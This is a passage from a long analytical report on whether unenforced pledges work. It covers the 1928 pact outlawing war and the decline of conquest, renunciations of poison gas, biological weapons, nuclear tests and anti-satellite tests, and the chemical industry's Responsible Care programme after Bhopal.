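There are several possible explanations. Nuclear weapons, the United Nations Charter and American military dominance all date from around 1945. Trade grew over the following decades, and the number of democracies rose from fewer than 20 in 1928 to at least 100. Stephen Walt, a Harvard scholar of the "realist" school, which explains states' actions by power and self-interest, favors two other explanations, nationalism and the cost of occupying hostile populations, according to Lawfare's *Laws of War*.

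These explanations all have weaknesses too. Glennon notes that democracies readily attack non-democracies, that nuclear powers have sponsored bloody wars between their clients, and that trade did not prevent war in 1914. But Hathaway and Shapiro did not test their explanation statistically against the others, which would be hard because so much changed within a few years.

They reply that the rival explanations depend on the pact. A government could use nuclear weapons to take territory, and they argue that it uses them for deterrence instead because it already accepts that might does not make right. They add that if conquest had merely stopped benefiting the conqueror, other countries would have found Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 puzzling. Instead, those countries called it illegal and imposed sanctions.

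This is good evidence that a rule against conquest exists, and most of the critics accept that it does. It is much weaker evidence that the rule reduced conquest or that it dates from 1928. Connections' *Aggressive Conquest and Territorial Title* recounts that Lenin demanded a peace without annexations in 1917 and Woodrow Wilson did the same in 1918. Goettlich's *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves* (2025) finds legal limits on conquest well before then. European empires brutally subjugated other peoples, but between 1815 and 1914 they took no territory from one another's established colonies.

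Glennon gives a simpler explanation for the peace settlement, writing that the Axis powers gave up their conquests because they lost. Defeat does not explain why the Western Allies kept so little territory, which gives some support to Hathaway and Shapiro's argument. But the Soviet Union, which had also joined the pact, kept large gains. As Gunitsky observes, even if the pact explains where the victors drew the borders in 1945, it does not necessarily explain why those borders held.

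As a direct test, Walt proposed looking for leaders who considered a war of conquest after 1928 and gave it up because it was illegal. Hathaway and Shapiro's book has no such case. They answer that law usually works by changing what states stand to gain, so a leader who holds back may never think about the law. Duck of Minerva's *Philosophy of Law and the Decline of War* defends them, arguing that leaders who obeyed the law against their own interests would be evidence for a different theory.

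That answer is reasonable, but it can be tested further. If the mechanism is right, officials planning to seize territory should have counted non-recognition and sanctions as reasons not to. Kido's diary has a little evidence of this in 1931, though the concern was not enough to restrain the army. Supporting the theory would take similar records from governments that held back after 1948.

### What counts as giving up conquest

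The 1928 pact renounced war and did not use the word "conquest". Wertheim accuses Hathaway and Shapiro of changing the standard for success by judging the pact on territorial wars alone. They reply that territory was one of the main reasons for fighting, and that the literature also shows a decline in interstate wars generally.

Glennon also objects to their definition of conquest. It leaves out wars in which the victor occupied a country without claiming sovereignty over it, wars that a multinational organisation approved, and wars that destroyed the losing state entirely. Hitler's occupation of France therefore does not count as a conquest.

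Measures of war in general are mixed. Glennon cites a count of 45 wars between states in the seven decades after 1928, compared with 37 in the seven decades before. But the number of states nearly tripled between 1928 and 2017, so wars became rarer relative to the number of states. He also calculates that average battle deaths per war doubled, from about 224,000 in wars that began between 1820 and 1929 to about 449,000 in those that began between 1930 and 2004. The Second World War accounts for 77% of the later deaths, so this comparison confirms the pact's early failure but reveals little about the period after 1945.

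The most serious challenge comes from better data on territorial conquest. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) found that attempts to conquer whole states became rare, but attempts to take parts of them remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. Before 1945, a government seeking conquest often started a war and then occupied a large area. More recently, governments have tended to seize a small place with few inhabitants and no garrison, and gamble that the owner will not fight for it.

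If states had come to respect one another's territory, small seizures should have declined along with large conquests, but they have not. Altman therefore concludes that governments are avoiding war rather than conquest, and that large conquests declined because war did. His 2026 book, *Taking Territory*, finds the same pattern in 175 attempts to take territory between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026).

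Large conquests have still declined sharply. The Economist estimates that about 1% of the world's population changed rulers through conquest in a typical decade between 1850 and 1940. Over a recent 40-year period, excluding Ukraine, the figure was below 0.001%.

Altman's findings count against the idea that loss of legal title is what deters conquerors. They fit the pact's wording better, since its signatories renounced war, but they do not show that the pact caused any state to avoid war. They also look like evidence that states substituted smaller seizures for war, since a government that takes an undefended island without firing a shot gains territory by force without starting what its neighbours would call a war. Such a seizure still breaks Article II, which allows states to settle disputes only by peaceful means.

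Governments have found other substitutes. They describe their wars as self-defence or police actions, and the US Congress has not formally declared war since the Second World War. Some governments also install friendly regimes instead of annexing land. The 2003 invasion of Iraq transferred no territory, so the conquest figures exclude it.

### What recent wars add

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was an attempt to take a whole country, the rarest kind of conquest by then. In *Is the Prohibition on the Use of Force Collapsing?*, Hathaway and Patrick (2025) write that three of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council now seem willing to abandon the prohibition. They cite Russia's war, China's bases on contested reefs in the South China Sea, and President Trump's refusal to rule out taking Greenland and the Panama Canal by force. They also concede that nuclear deterrence and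 economic ties helped restrain the great powers in earlier decades, a more modest claim than the book makes.

Most UN members have rejected Russia's annexations, but Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Legitimate land grabs* (2025) reports that the initial outrage has weakened. US-led talks in 2026 raised the possibility of Ukraine giving up territory, according to an article in Just Security's *Annexation* collection. Such a settlement would matter for the theory because refusing recognition is supposed to be the penalty for conquest. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) warns that other powers may be more tempted by conquest if Russia keeps Ukrainian land, particularly with international recognition. On Altman's account, recognition should matter less, and large conquests should remain rare as long as governments fear that such conquests would start wars.

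The wider renunciation of war looks weaker than the rule against annexation. In May 2026, an article from IAI, an Italian research institute, listed two American wars against Iran, in 2025 and 2026, and attempts at forcible regime change in Venezuela and Cuba. Ordinary citizens may make a similar distinction. In *Contemplating Conquest*, Cavari, Efrat and Yair surveyed Israelis about Syrian land that Israel seized in December 2024 and found more support for holding it militarily than for settling or annexing it.

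Goettlich expects the rule to change rather than disappear. In the nineteenth century, empires applied it to one another and to hardly anyone else, and a future version could again protect some countries but not others.

### How a broken pledge became useful

The pact had restrained none of the aggressors, but Allied officials used it during and after the war. In 1940 the international lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht advised the US attorney general, Robert Jackson, that the pact had destroyed the old basis of neutrality. Jackson used this argument in 1941 to defend the legality of Lend-Lease, under which the United States, still officially at peace, supplied Britain and other countries fighting the Axis.

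When the Allies tried Nazi leaders at Nuremberg after the war, prosecutors needed to show that aggressive war was already unlawful when the defendants launched it. They could cite the pact, which Germany had signed. Mueller thinks the victors would have held the trials without the pact.

The United Nations Charter of 1945 then prohibited the threat or use of force against any state's territory or independence, in Article 2(4), and allowed the Security Council to authorise military action against an aggressor. Unenforced law of the kind Levinson wanted had not protected Manchuria or Ethiopia. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, an international coalition drove it out because governments with large armies were willing to fight for the rule.

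It is uncertain how much the pact shaped the UN Charter. Hathaway and Shapiro stress that Shotwell, who had promoted the pact, wrote an early draft of the Charter for the State Department in 1942. Wertheim replies that Shotwell had always wanted enforceable sanctions, and that American planners drew more on the League of Nations, the British Empire and the Allies' wartime councils. Glennon adds that the Charter's key terms, "territorial integrity" and "political independence", came from the League's founding document of 1919.

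Mueller believes the world would have turned out much the same if nobody had signed the pact. Hathaway and Shapiro respond that if two fires burn down a house, each is a cause, even though either alone would have destroyed it. That may be a sound account of causation, but on that analogy the pact made no difference to the outcome. They also accept that some other treaty would probably have restricted war eventually, which leaves them claiming only that the pact did so earlier. The best support for this claim is Stimson's note, in which he gave the pact as his reason for refusing to recognise Japan's conquest.

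The pact failed to restrain states in its first decade. It may have helped later governments establish and justify a rule that they could enforce, but only after they had won a war. Hathaway and Shapiro themselves accept that the attempt to outlaw war would have failed if the Allies had lost.

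## What happened when states gave up weapons or weapons tests without inspection?

The signatories of the 1928 pact said they would give up war. Giving up one weapon is a smaller sacrifice, because a government can still fight by other means. Governments have made narrower promises about poison gas, biological weapons, nuclear tests and anti-satellite missiles without allowing inspection. These promises differ in whether outsiders could see a breach and whether they could answer it in kind. The gas and biological promises were treaties, but neither came with inspectors or a fixed penalty.

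### Poison gas after the First World War

Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War and injured around a million. In 1899 the European powers had renounced projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. German troops made the first large gas attack at Ypres in Belgium in 1915 by releasing chlorine from cylinders, and German officials argued that the 1899 pledge covered only projectiles.

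The Geneva Protocol of June 1925 banned the use in war of poison gas and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices", according to *1925 Geneva Protocol Text* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. NTI says the negotiators also added bacteriological warfare to the ban at Poland's suggestion.

The signatories promised only not to use these weapons, and could still make and store them. NTI's *Geneva Protocol* adds that the agreement had no means of verification and that many governments joined with reservations. Under the French reservation of 1926, the promise held only towards other parties, and it lapsed towards any enemy that used gas first or whose allies did. Enough reservations of this kind turned the Protocol into a promise not to strike first. They narrowed the pledge but also gave it its only penalty, since a government that broke it could expect gas in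 return.

Italy ratified the Geneva Protocol in 1928 and began using mustard gas against Ethiopia, another party, in December 1935. Red Cross doctors treated the victims, and Emperor Haile Selassie described the attacks to the League of Nations in June 1936. The League had imposed economic sanctions over the invasion, but not on oil. It added no penalty for the gas and lifted the sanctions that July. Italy claimed it was responding to Ethiopian atrocities.

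Japan used gas in China from 1937 and also used biological weapons there. This went against its signature of the Geneva Protocol, but the treaty did not bind Japan until it ratified it in 1970.

In Europe, by contrast, Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union had large stocks of poison gas but fought for years without using it on a large scale in battle. Nazi Germany murdered millions of people with gas, most of them Jews, so it held back only against enemies who were armed.

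### Why armies in Europe did not use gas

Fear of retaliation best explains who suffered gas attacks and who did not. Ethiopia and China had little or no gas of their own and little protection against it, while Britain and Germany could attack each other's cities with gas. Churchill announced in May 1942 that Britain would retaliate if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union.

In July 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, Churchill asked his military chiefs for a cold-blooded assessment of using gas on Germany. They advised against it, partly because Germany could reply in kind and partly because they did not expect gas to be decisive. Four years earlier, British commanders had planned to use gas on German troops if they landed on English beaches, although Britain had promised not to use it first. Germany never invaded, so nobody knows whether Britain would have kept its promise.

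The British plan also suggests that gas had some military use, though it was unattractive for many purposes. It depends on the weather, it contaminates ground that an attacker wants to cross, and soldiers with masks can withstand much of it. These drawbacks made gas less tempting against a well-equipped army than against Ethiopians who had no masks.

The effect of moral revulsion is harder to separate from other causes, but the best evidence for it comes from the Pacific. The United States did not ratify the Protocol until 1975, and by early 1945 Japan had little ability to retaliate with gas against American forces. American officers considered using gas against Japanese troops in island fortifications, where it might have saved many American lives, but its use was never approved. President Roosevelt had publicly promised in 1943 that the United States would not use gas first. Fear of retaliation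 and treaty obligations poorly explain this restraint, although American forces were also poorly prepared to use gas.

The threat of retaliation explains the pattern better than the norm does, and the low military value of gas kept the temptation to use it small. The norm probably helped by making leaders reluctant to use gas first and armies reluctant to prepare for it. It did little for countries that could not defend themselves. Iraq joined the Geneva Protocol in 1931 but used gas repeatedly in the 1980s against Iran, which could not respond on anything like the same scale, and other governments did little to punish Iraq.

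*The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026) is more favourable, crediting the agreement with upholding the norm through decades of serious challenges. It also reports that most parties have now withdrawn their reservations. Later treaties oblige them "never under any circumstances" to possess biological or chemical weapons, which leaves them none to retaliate with.

### Biological weapons after 1969

In March 1968, thousands of sheep died near Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army test site in Utah, after an open-air test of nerve agent. The Army paid the ranchers but did not accept responsibility. The deaths added to protests over the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The following year, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for an immediate review of chemical and biological weapons, according to the Office of the Historian's collection of US government records, *Chemical and Biological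 Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. In February 1970, after members of Congress pointed out that he had not mentioned toxins, he renounced those too, and he asked nothing of other governments in return for either decision.

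Nixon had renounced biological weapons, but the nerve agent that apparently killed the sheep is a chemical weapon. On chemical weapons he promised only that the United States would not use them first, and he kept the option of using tear gas and herbicides. *Deception & Misdirection*, from the Capital Research Center, a conservative American think tank, calls the sheep deaths the event that did most to bring about the renunciation, but disputes the usual account of them. Public pressure may well explain the timing of the review, but it explains less well why Nixon gave up biological weapons in particular.

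The low military value of biological weapons explains that choice better. The armed forces had less use for them than for the other weapons under review, and the United States could already deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Officials also had reason to worry that biological weapons, though of little use to a superpower, could be valuable to a poorer enemy. The United States therefore gave up little, and it might have wound down its programme even without the pledge.

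The government made its compliance partly visible by destroying the stocks and turning over part of Fort Detrick, the centre of the old programme in Maryland, to cancer research. *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (Byron, 2012) counts this conversion among the benefits of the decision. But outsiders could not confirm that the government had kept nothing back. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that a CIA official had kept a small supply of toxin in defiance of Nixon's order and without the president's knowledge.

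### The secret Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its parties promised not to develop, make or store biological weapons, but the treaty gave nobody a right to inspect. A party that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's sponsors, had a veto.

Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up a network of nominally civilian institutes to expand its weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected the cause, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign governments could not investigate at the site. The scale of the programme emerged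 only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged its existence in 1992.

The concealment lasted about 15 years. In the earlier example of two companies, if cheating could stay hidden that long, only a pledger with a δ above 0.95 would have kept its word. The Soviet government also had more reason than the companies to expect to keep the secret, because it controlled the press, travel and the careers of everyone involved.

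Accounts of the Soviet programme's motive conflict. Capital Research Center says the Soviets used the treaty as an opportunity once their rival had disarmed. Some scientists who left the programme have said that they and their superiors believed the Americans were still making biological weapons in secret. If the first account is right, only inspections in the Soviet Union could have helped, but if the scientists are right, Soviet visits to American laboratories might have done some good by showing that the American renunciation was real. Both motives may have been present, since leaders who wanted the programme had good reason to encourage the belief that the other side was cheating.

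The treaty therefore did not visibly restrain the government that mattered most to the United States. Most of its other members complied, but few of them had ever wanted such weapons, so their compliance is weak evidence that the treaty had an effect.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread radioactive fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Over the next few years scientists found fallout from nuclear tests in milk and in children's teeth, and testing became a political issue far from the test sites.

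In August 1958 a conference of Western and Soviet-bloc experts in Geneva concluded that a system for detecting nuclear tests could work. The day after it closed, President Eisenhower offered to negotiate and to suspend American tests, and the Soviet Union accepted a week later. The United States then rushed through a series of tests in Nevada, finishing on 30 October, the day before its suspension began. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in the first days of November. Both countries then stopped testing, as did Britain.

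This moratorium consisted of separate national statements, which each government could revise. In 1959, with the talks stalled, the United States and Britain extended their suspensions to the end of the year. The Soviet Union announced that it would not test until another country did. Time magazine pointed out that the United States then had to choose between letting the suspension continue and taking the propaganda loss of testing first. At the end of the year Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice. France, which had made no such pledge, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

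Other governments could easily detect a large test in the open air. The explosion throws radioactive debris high into the atmosphere, where winds carry it across borders and aircraft can collect samples. Distant instruments also pick up the pressure wave. But when a test was underground, seismographs could record the tremor but not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake. Data from the 1958 tests persuaded American scientists that telling the two apart was harder than the Geneva experts had thought.

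The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. According to JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet Union feared that such visits could be used for spying and could expose how greatly it had exaggerated the number of nuclear weapons it could deliver. The promise also left room for very small nuclear experiments. During the moratorium, scientists at Los Alamos secretly carried out a few dozen weapons-safety experiments that released tiny amounts of nuclear energy, but officials did not regard these as tests.

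### How the moratorium ended

The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and it did so on 1 September. The announcement cited the crisis over Germany, where the Berlin Wall had gone up less than three weeks before. The Kennedy administration called the decision "primarily a form of atomic blackmail" (White House, 1961). A fuller statement, preserved by the American Presidency Project, accused the Soviet government of abandoning serious negotiations so that it would be free to test.

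Those statements came from an interested party. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) attributes the end of the moratorium to pressure for tests on both sides of the Cold War, including from Americans who wanted to develop small tactical weapons. Kennedy had supported a test ban since 1956 and had promised to exhaust diplomacy before resuming even underground tests, so a different president might have ended the moratorium before the Soviets did.

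Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place ten days later, but the United States did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962. By then the Soviet Union had carried out more than 50 tests, including one of about 50 megatons, the largest explosion ever made. A series on that scale takes months to prepare, and the Soviet government had prepared it in secret while the talks continued. Everyone could see the breach once the tests began, but by then the Soviet Union had a lead of several months.

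In terms of the two-company game, the American return to testing was a real penalty, but Soviet leaders accepted it because they expected to gain more by testing first. They may also have expected the United States to resume soon anyway, in which case they gained very little by holding back.

### What the 1963 treaty kept

The new tests brought fallout back into the news, and in October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis gave both governments a further reason to seek agreement. On 5 August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. It dealt with fallout by banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space (National Security Archive, 2003).

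The treaty kept only the part of the moratorium that each government could check without inspectors on the other's territory. The three signatories never tested in the atmosphere again, but France and China, which did not sign, continued to do so until 1974 and 1980. The signatories moved their programmes underground, where they exploded more than a thousand devices over the following decades.

Under the Partial Test Ban Treaty, states replaced atmospheric tests with underground ones on a large scale, which did much less harm. The treaty succeeded in reducing fallout, which had alarmed the public in the 1950s, but it did little to slow the development of new weapons. It probably lasted because weapons laboratories could keep testing underground, whereas the earlier moratorium had required them to stop.

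A ban on all nuclear explosions came only in 1996, and it has never entered into force. Gungor (2026), in *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban*, reports that nine countries whose ratification the ban needs, including the United States, Russia and China, have still not ratified it. In late 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Jackie Cabasso, a disarmament campaigner, told the news agency IPS that Russia and China were testing missiles, not nuclear explosives, and that Trump had not specified which he meant. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general was still urging nuclear powers to maintain their pauses in nuclear testing.

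### Anti-satellite missile tests since 2022

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a ground-launched missile. The test created more than 1,800 pieces of trackable debris, and in June 2022 the International Space Station had to move to avoid some of them. *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, by the space security non-profit Secure World Foundation, says the test largely prompted the American pledge that followed.

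That pledge, in the White House's *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space* (2022), commits the United States "not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing". A direct-ascent missile flies from the Earth's surface or an aircraft to its target without first entering orbit. The State Department described the commitment as "verifiable and attributable by many parties", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022). Many countries and companies track objects in orbit and would easily detect a satellite breaking into hundreds of pieces.

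The pledge's wording leaves a lot unrestricted. Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted that the United States could still test anti-satellite missiles without destroying a satellite. Secure World Foundation noted that the pledge does not prevent governments from developing the weapons or using them in a war. One Western diplomat told Sooi (2023), in *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests*, that the Americans had their own freedom to operate in space in mind when they chose the words "destructive" and "direct-ascent".

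Canada joined in May 2022, and 37 countries had pledged by October 2023. By August 2026 the number was 38, including every member of the European Union, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns of rising threats in space*. Many more countries support the commitment in principle, and in December 2022, 155 voted for a UN resolution urging all states to make it, with 9 against and 9 abstaining. Some governments told Sooi that they lacked the technical and legal expertise to judge what a pledge would involve.

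Only the United States, Russia, China and India have ever destroyed a satellite with such a missile, and of these only the United States has pledged to stop. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and India abstained. The other 37 states that made the pledge had never destroyed a satellite this way.

Russia and China say they want a binding treaty on weapons in space instead, and they suspect the Americans' motives. A Chinese representative told Sooi that a country that has already shown it can destroy a satellite has little need to test again, so the United States gives up almost nothing by making the pledge, while the pledge takes away a signal that a threatened country might want to send. The representative also recalled that the United States shot down a failing satellite in 2008 and described it as a safety measure rather than a test. A country could use a similar description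 to get round the pledge in future.

Self-interest explains the American position well. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the United States relies heavily on satellites and since the Cold War has not stated any intention of fielding a dedicated weapon of this type. The Defense Department was among the earliest supporters of the pledge. Tests also do lasting damage. *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (Samson and Brett, 2026) counts 2,773 pieces of debris from past weapons tests still in orbit, most of them from a single Chinese test in 2007.

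### Has the anti-satellite pledge changed anything?

The Russian test of November 2021 was still the most recent when Smith (2026), in *Meink*, reviewed the restrictions on American space weapons in September 2026. That looks like success, but such tests were always rare. Counting the American interception of 2008, there were five between the start of 1985 and the end of 2021, or one every 7.4 years. If they occurred at random at that rate, the chance of none in the 4.6 years after the American pledge would be

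e^(−4.6/7.4) ≈ 0.54.

A gap this long without a test would be more likely than not even if the pledge had no effect. The chance falls to about 29% if the assumed rate of testing is based only on the years since 2007, when tests resumed after a long break. At the slower rate, which includes earlier years, the world would have to go about 22 years without a test before the chance fell below 5%. Even then, much of the restraint would come from countries that never made the pledge.

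Meanwhile the competition has moved to weapons that the pledge does not cover. On 14 September 2026 Air Force Secretary Troy Meink revealed that the United States had "space control weapons" in orbit, the first time an American official had said so. West (2026), in *U.S. Weapons in Orbit*, lists what officials have not disclosed, including how many there are and what they do. Secure World Foundation, in *US has on-orbit space control weapons*, thinks they are probably jammers or similar devices, because American policy is to avoid making debris. If so, the United States is respecting both the wording of its pledge and its purpose, which was to limit debris.

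Since 2004, Russia has promoted a different promise, not to be the first to place weapons in orbit. Secure World Foundation's *Multilateral Space Security Initiatives* (2023) counts 37 countries that have made the promise, but notes evidence that Russia itself may have tested weapons in orbit in 2017, 2019 and 2021. Breaches of this promise are much harder to prove, because a satellite that can inspect or refuel another may also be able to damage it.

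The wider diplomacy has gone badly. Raju (2026) reports in *Space security governance* that procedural disputes have slowed UN talks, and that other states could regard the missile interceptors the United States plans to put in orbit as anti-satellite weapons. Pakistan argued in October 2026 that voluntary measures could not replace legal obligations (Arab News, *Pakistan calls for legally binding treaty to prevent arms race*). The UN working group on the subject is due to make its recommendations in 2028.

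### When retaliation can replace enforcement

| Renunciation | Could others see a breach? | Could they answer in kind? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas between the main powers in Europe, 1939–45 | Yes | Yes | No large-scale use in battle |
| Gas against Ethiopia and China | Yes | Hardly | Broken |
| Biological weapons, from 1972 | No, for about 15 years | The United States had given them up | Broken in secret by the Soviet Union |
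| All nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Large ones, yes | Yes, after a delay | Broken after nearly three years |
| Nuclear tests above ground, from 1963 | Yes | Yes | Kept by the original signatories |
| Destructive anti-satellite missile tests, from 2022 | Yes | Only by making more debris | No known breach so far |

Half a dozen cases are too few to establish a rule, and governments chose which weapons to renounce partly by how much they wanted them. But comparing Europe with Ethiopia on gas is unusually informative, because the promise was the same, a breach would have been visible in both places, and the main difference was the victim's ability to retaliate.

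The Soviet Union broke the testing moratorium in 1961 even though it knew that others would detect its tests and that the United States could resume its own. Violations of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which replaced the moratorium, were just as easy to detect and retaliate against, but the treaty lasted. The likeliest reason is that the signatories could still get most of what they wanted by testing underground. A threat of retaliation that is too weak to stop a government from doing something it badly wants to do may be enough once the government has an acceptable alternative.

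Retaliation also works better against the use of a weapon than against its possession. The victims of a gas attack know at once that it has happened, whereas a secret laboratory harms no one until something leaks, and states usually retaliate against a hidden arsenal by building one of their own. In space, a country that answered one destructive test with another would add to the debris threatening its own satellites, so any penalty would have to be diplomatic or economic.

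Relying on retaliation carries its own danger, because governments must keep the weapon they have promised not to use. In December 1943, German bombers attacked the Italian port of Bari and hit an American ship secretly carrying mustard gas bombs, which were held in case Germany used gas first. Neither side had broken its promise, but the gas killed more than 80 servicemen and an unknown number of civilians.

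## Did the chemical industry's promises after Bhopal reduce pollution and accidents?

The chemical industry's response to the Bhopal disaster is one of the best-measured unenforced schemes to follow a disaster. More than a hundred American chemical companies made the same promises while over a thousand others did not, and federal agencies collected data on pollution and accidents from both groups. In most of the weapons cases, only two or three governments mattered, which leaves researchers little to compare.

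On 3 December 1984, the toxic gas methyl isocyanate leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, in what remains the deadliest industrial accident on record. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) puts the death toll at between 3,000 and 10,000, with many thousands more injured. Other estimates of the death toll reach 20,000.

Bhopal hurt the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%, according to industry polls that King and Lenox cite. Only people living within a few miles of a plant tended to distinguish one company from another. Insurers grew wary of anything to do with chemicals. A Dow Chemical vice-president later said that his company could have the best record in the world and still be hurt by someone else's accident.

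### What members promised

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade association (now the American Chemistry Council), made Responsible Care a condition of membership. The programme had ten guiding principles, such as reporting hazards promptly to officials and the public. Its six codes covered emergency response and community awareness, pollution prevention, process safety, workers' health and safety, distribution, and the care of products after sale. The codes listed more than 100 management practices but let each company choose its own targets. No company gave up a chemical or a process, so this was a pledge about conduct rather than a renunciation.

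Every year each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. At first no outsider checked these reports, and the association expelled nobody for poor performance. Antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another. Most of the pressure was informal. At regional meetings, chief executives of leading companies urged laggards to improve.

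*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes how campaigners tested one of the promises by telephone. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group called 192 member plants with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question, or about 10% of all the plants called. The group repeated the survey in 1998, two years after the association introduced reviews by other companies, and found that 25% of plants were willing and able to give the required information.

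### Did the worst polluters join?

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies, using federal Toxics Release Inventory data from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990. These members were large and owned roughly a third of the plants.

The two researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, using federal rules on reporting accidental spills. A company must report a spill of one pound or more of the most dangerous substances, but the threshold for the mildest is 5,000 pounds, so a pound of the most dangerous counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the mildest. The researchers then estimated how much pollution to expect each year from a plant of a given size in a given industry. They classified a plant as dirty for its type if it emitted more than that.

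Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, and so were companies in the more polluting branches of the industry. Adverse selection predicts this, but most members had not chosen the programme on its merits, because they already belonged to the association when it adopted the programme. In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data, these companies owned about 89% of members' plants.

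Companies that joined after 1990 are more informative, because they knew what they were joining. They too were dirtier than the companies that stayed out, which supports adverse selection. But King and Lenox found no rush of polluters into the programme and no sign that clean companies were leaving to protect their reputations. They also noted that members might look dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

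### Did members cut pollution faster?

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the ten years. King and Lenox compared how fast members and non-members improved before and after the programme began. From 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by about 2. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for lasting differences between companies.

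Members improved more slowly than nonmembers, relative to others in the same line of business, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when each company was compared with itself over time. That check is weak because it relies only on companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, and few did.

King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care could also have led non-member companies to clean up faster, by drawing campaigners' attention to them. If so, comparing members with non-members understates what the programme achieved.

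Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also objected to the data. King and Lenox had tracked changes in plant size partly through output ratios that companies reported to the government. For a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth, a company might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used yearly employee numbers instead, and added instrumental variables.

One set of instruments describes a company's other plants, as in the example of Dow's plants in New Jersey and Louisiana. Another instrument is whether the company belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed. Existing members had to adopt the programme or leave, so earlier membership strongly predicts participation. The method assumes that earlier membership has no other connection with later pollution, after controlling for factors such as a plant's size, industry and past emissions.

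That assumption is debatable. The association had attracted unusually dirty companies, which may have found pollution harder to cut for reasons unrelated to Responsible Care. The instruments produced compatible estimates, but they could all share the same error.

In the published version of the study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across the sample, so the difference equals between three and four years of decline.

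The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier draft, which covered fewer plants and measured air pollution per employee, estimated an increase of about 5%, which was not statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase). Neither version supports the idea that membership cut pollution substantially, but it is less certain that membership increased pollution.

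Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest two ways a promise to reduce pollution could have increased it. Regulators may have watched members less closely, or companies may have treated membership as a substitute for costly pollution cuts. They did not design their study to test either explanation.

### Did members have fewer accidents?

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable result on safety. They counted 304 workplace accidents between 1988 and 2001 that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants, so members again did worse in the raw figures.

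The economists then used a model to estimate how many accidents members' plants would have with and without the programme. The estimated rate was 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year without it and 1.32 with it, a fall of 2.99, or 69.3%. For accidents that involved leaks, fires or explosions, or breaches of rules related to the programme's codes, the estimated fall was 5.75 per 100 plants.

The instrument for Responsible Care membership was the share of a company's toxic emissions that were hazardous air pollutants, which federal rules required companies to cut. Joining meant less extra work for companies that had to make these cuts anyway. Equipment that burns or absorbs fumes does not prevent falls or burst tanks, so the share should affect membership without directly affecting accidents.

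There are good reasons to doubt the size of the estimate:

- It was statistically significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%, and there was no significant effect on fatal accidents.
- The model implies that without the programme members would have had nearly four times as many accidents per plant as non-members. Members were larger and dirtier, but that is a very big gap.
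- Without the programme, according to the model, leaks, fires, explosions and code-related accidents would have occurred at a rate of 6.70 per 100 plants, although the rate for accidents of all kinds was only 4.31. A part cannot be larger than the whole. The two figures come from separate calculations, and the contradiction suggests that neither is precise.
- When the economists matched similar plants instead of using the instrument, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

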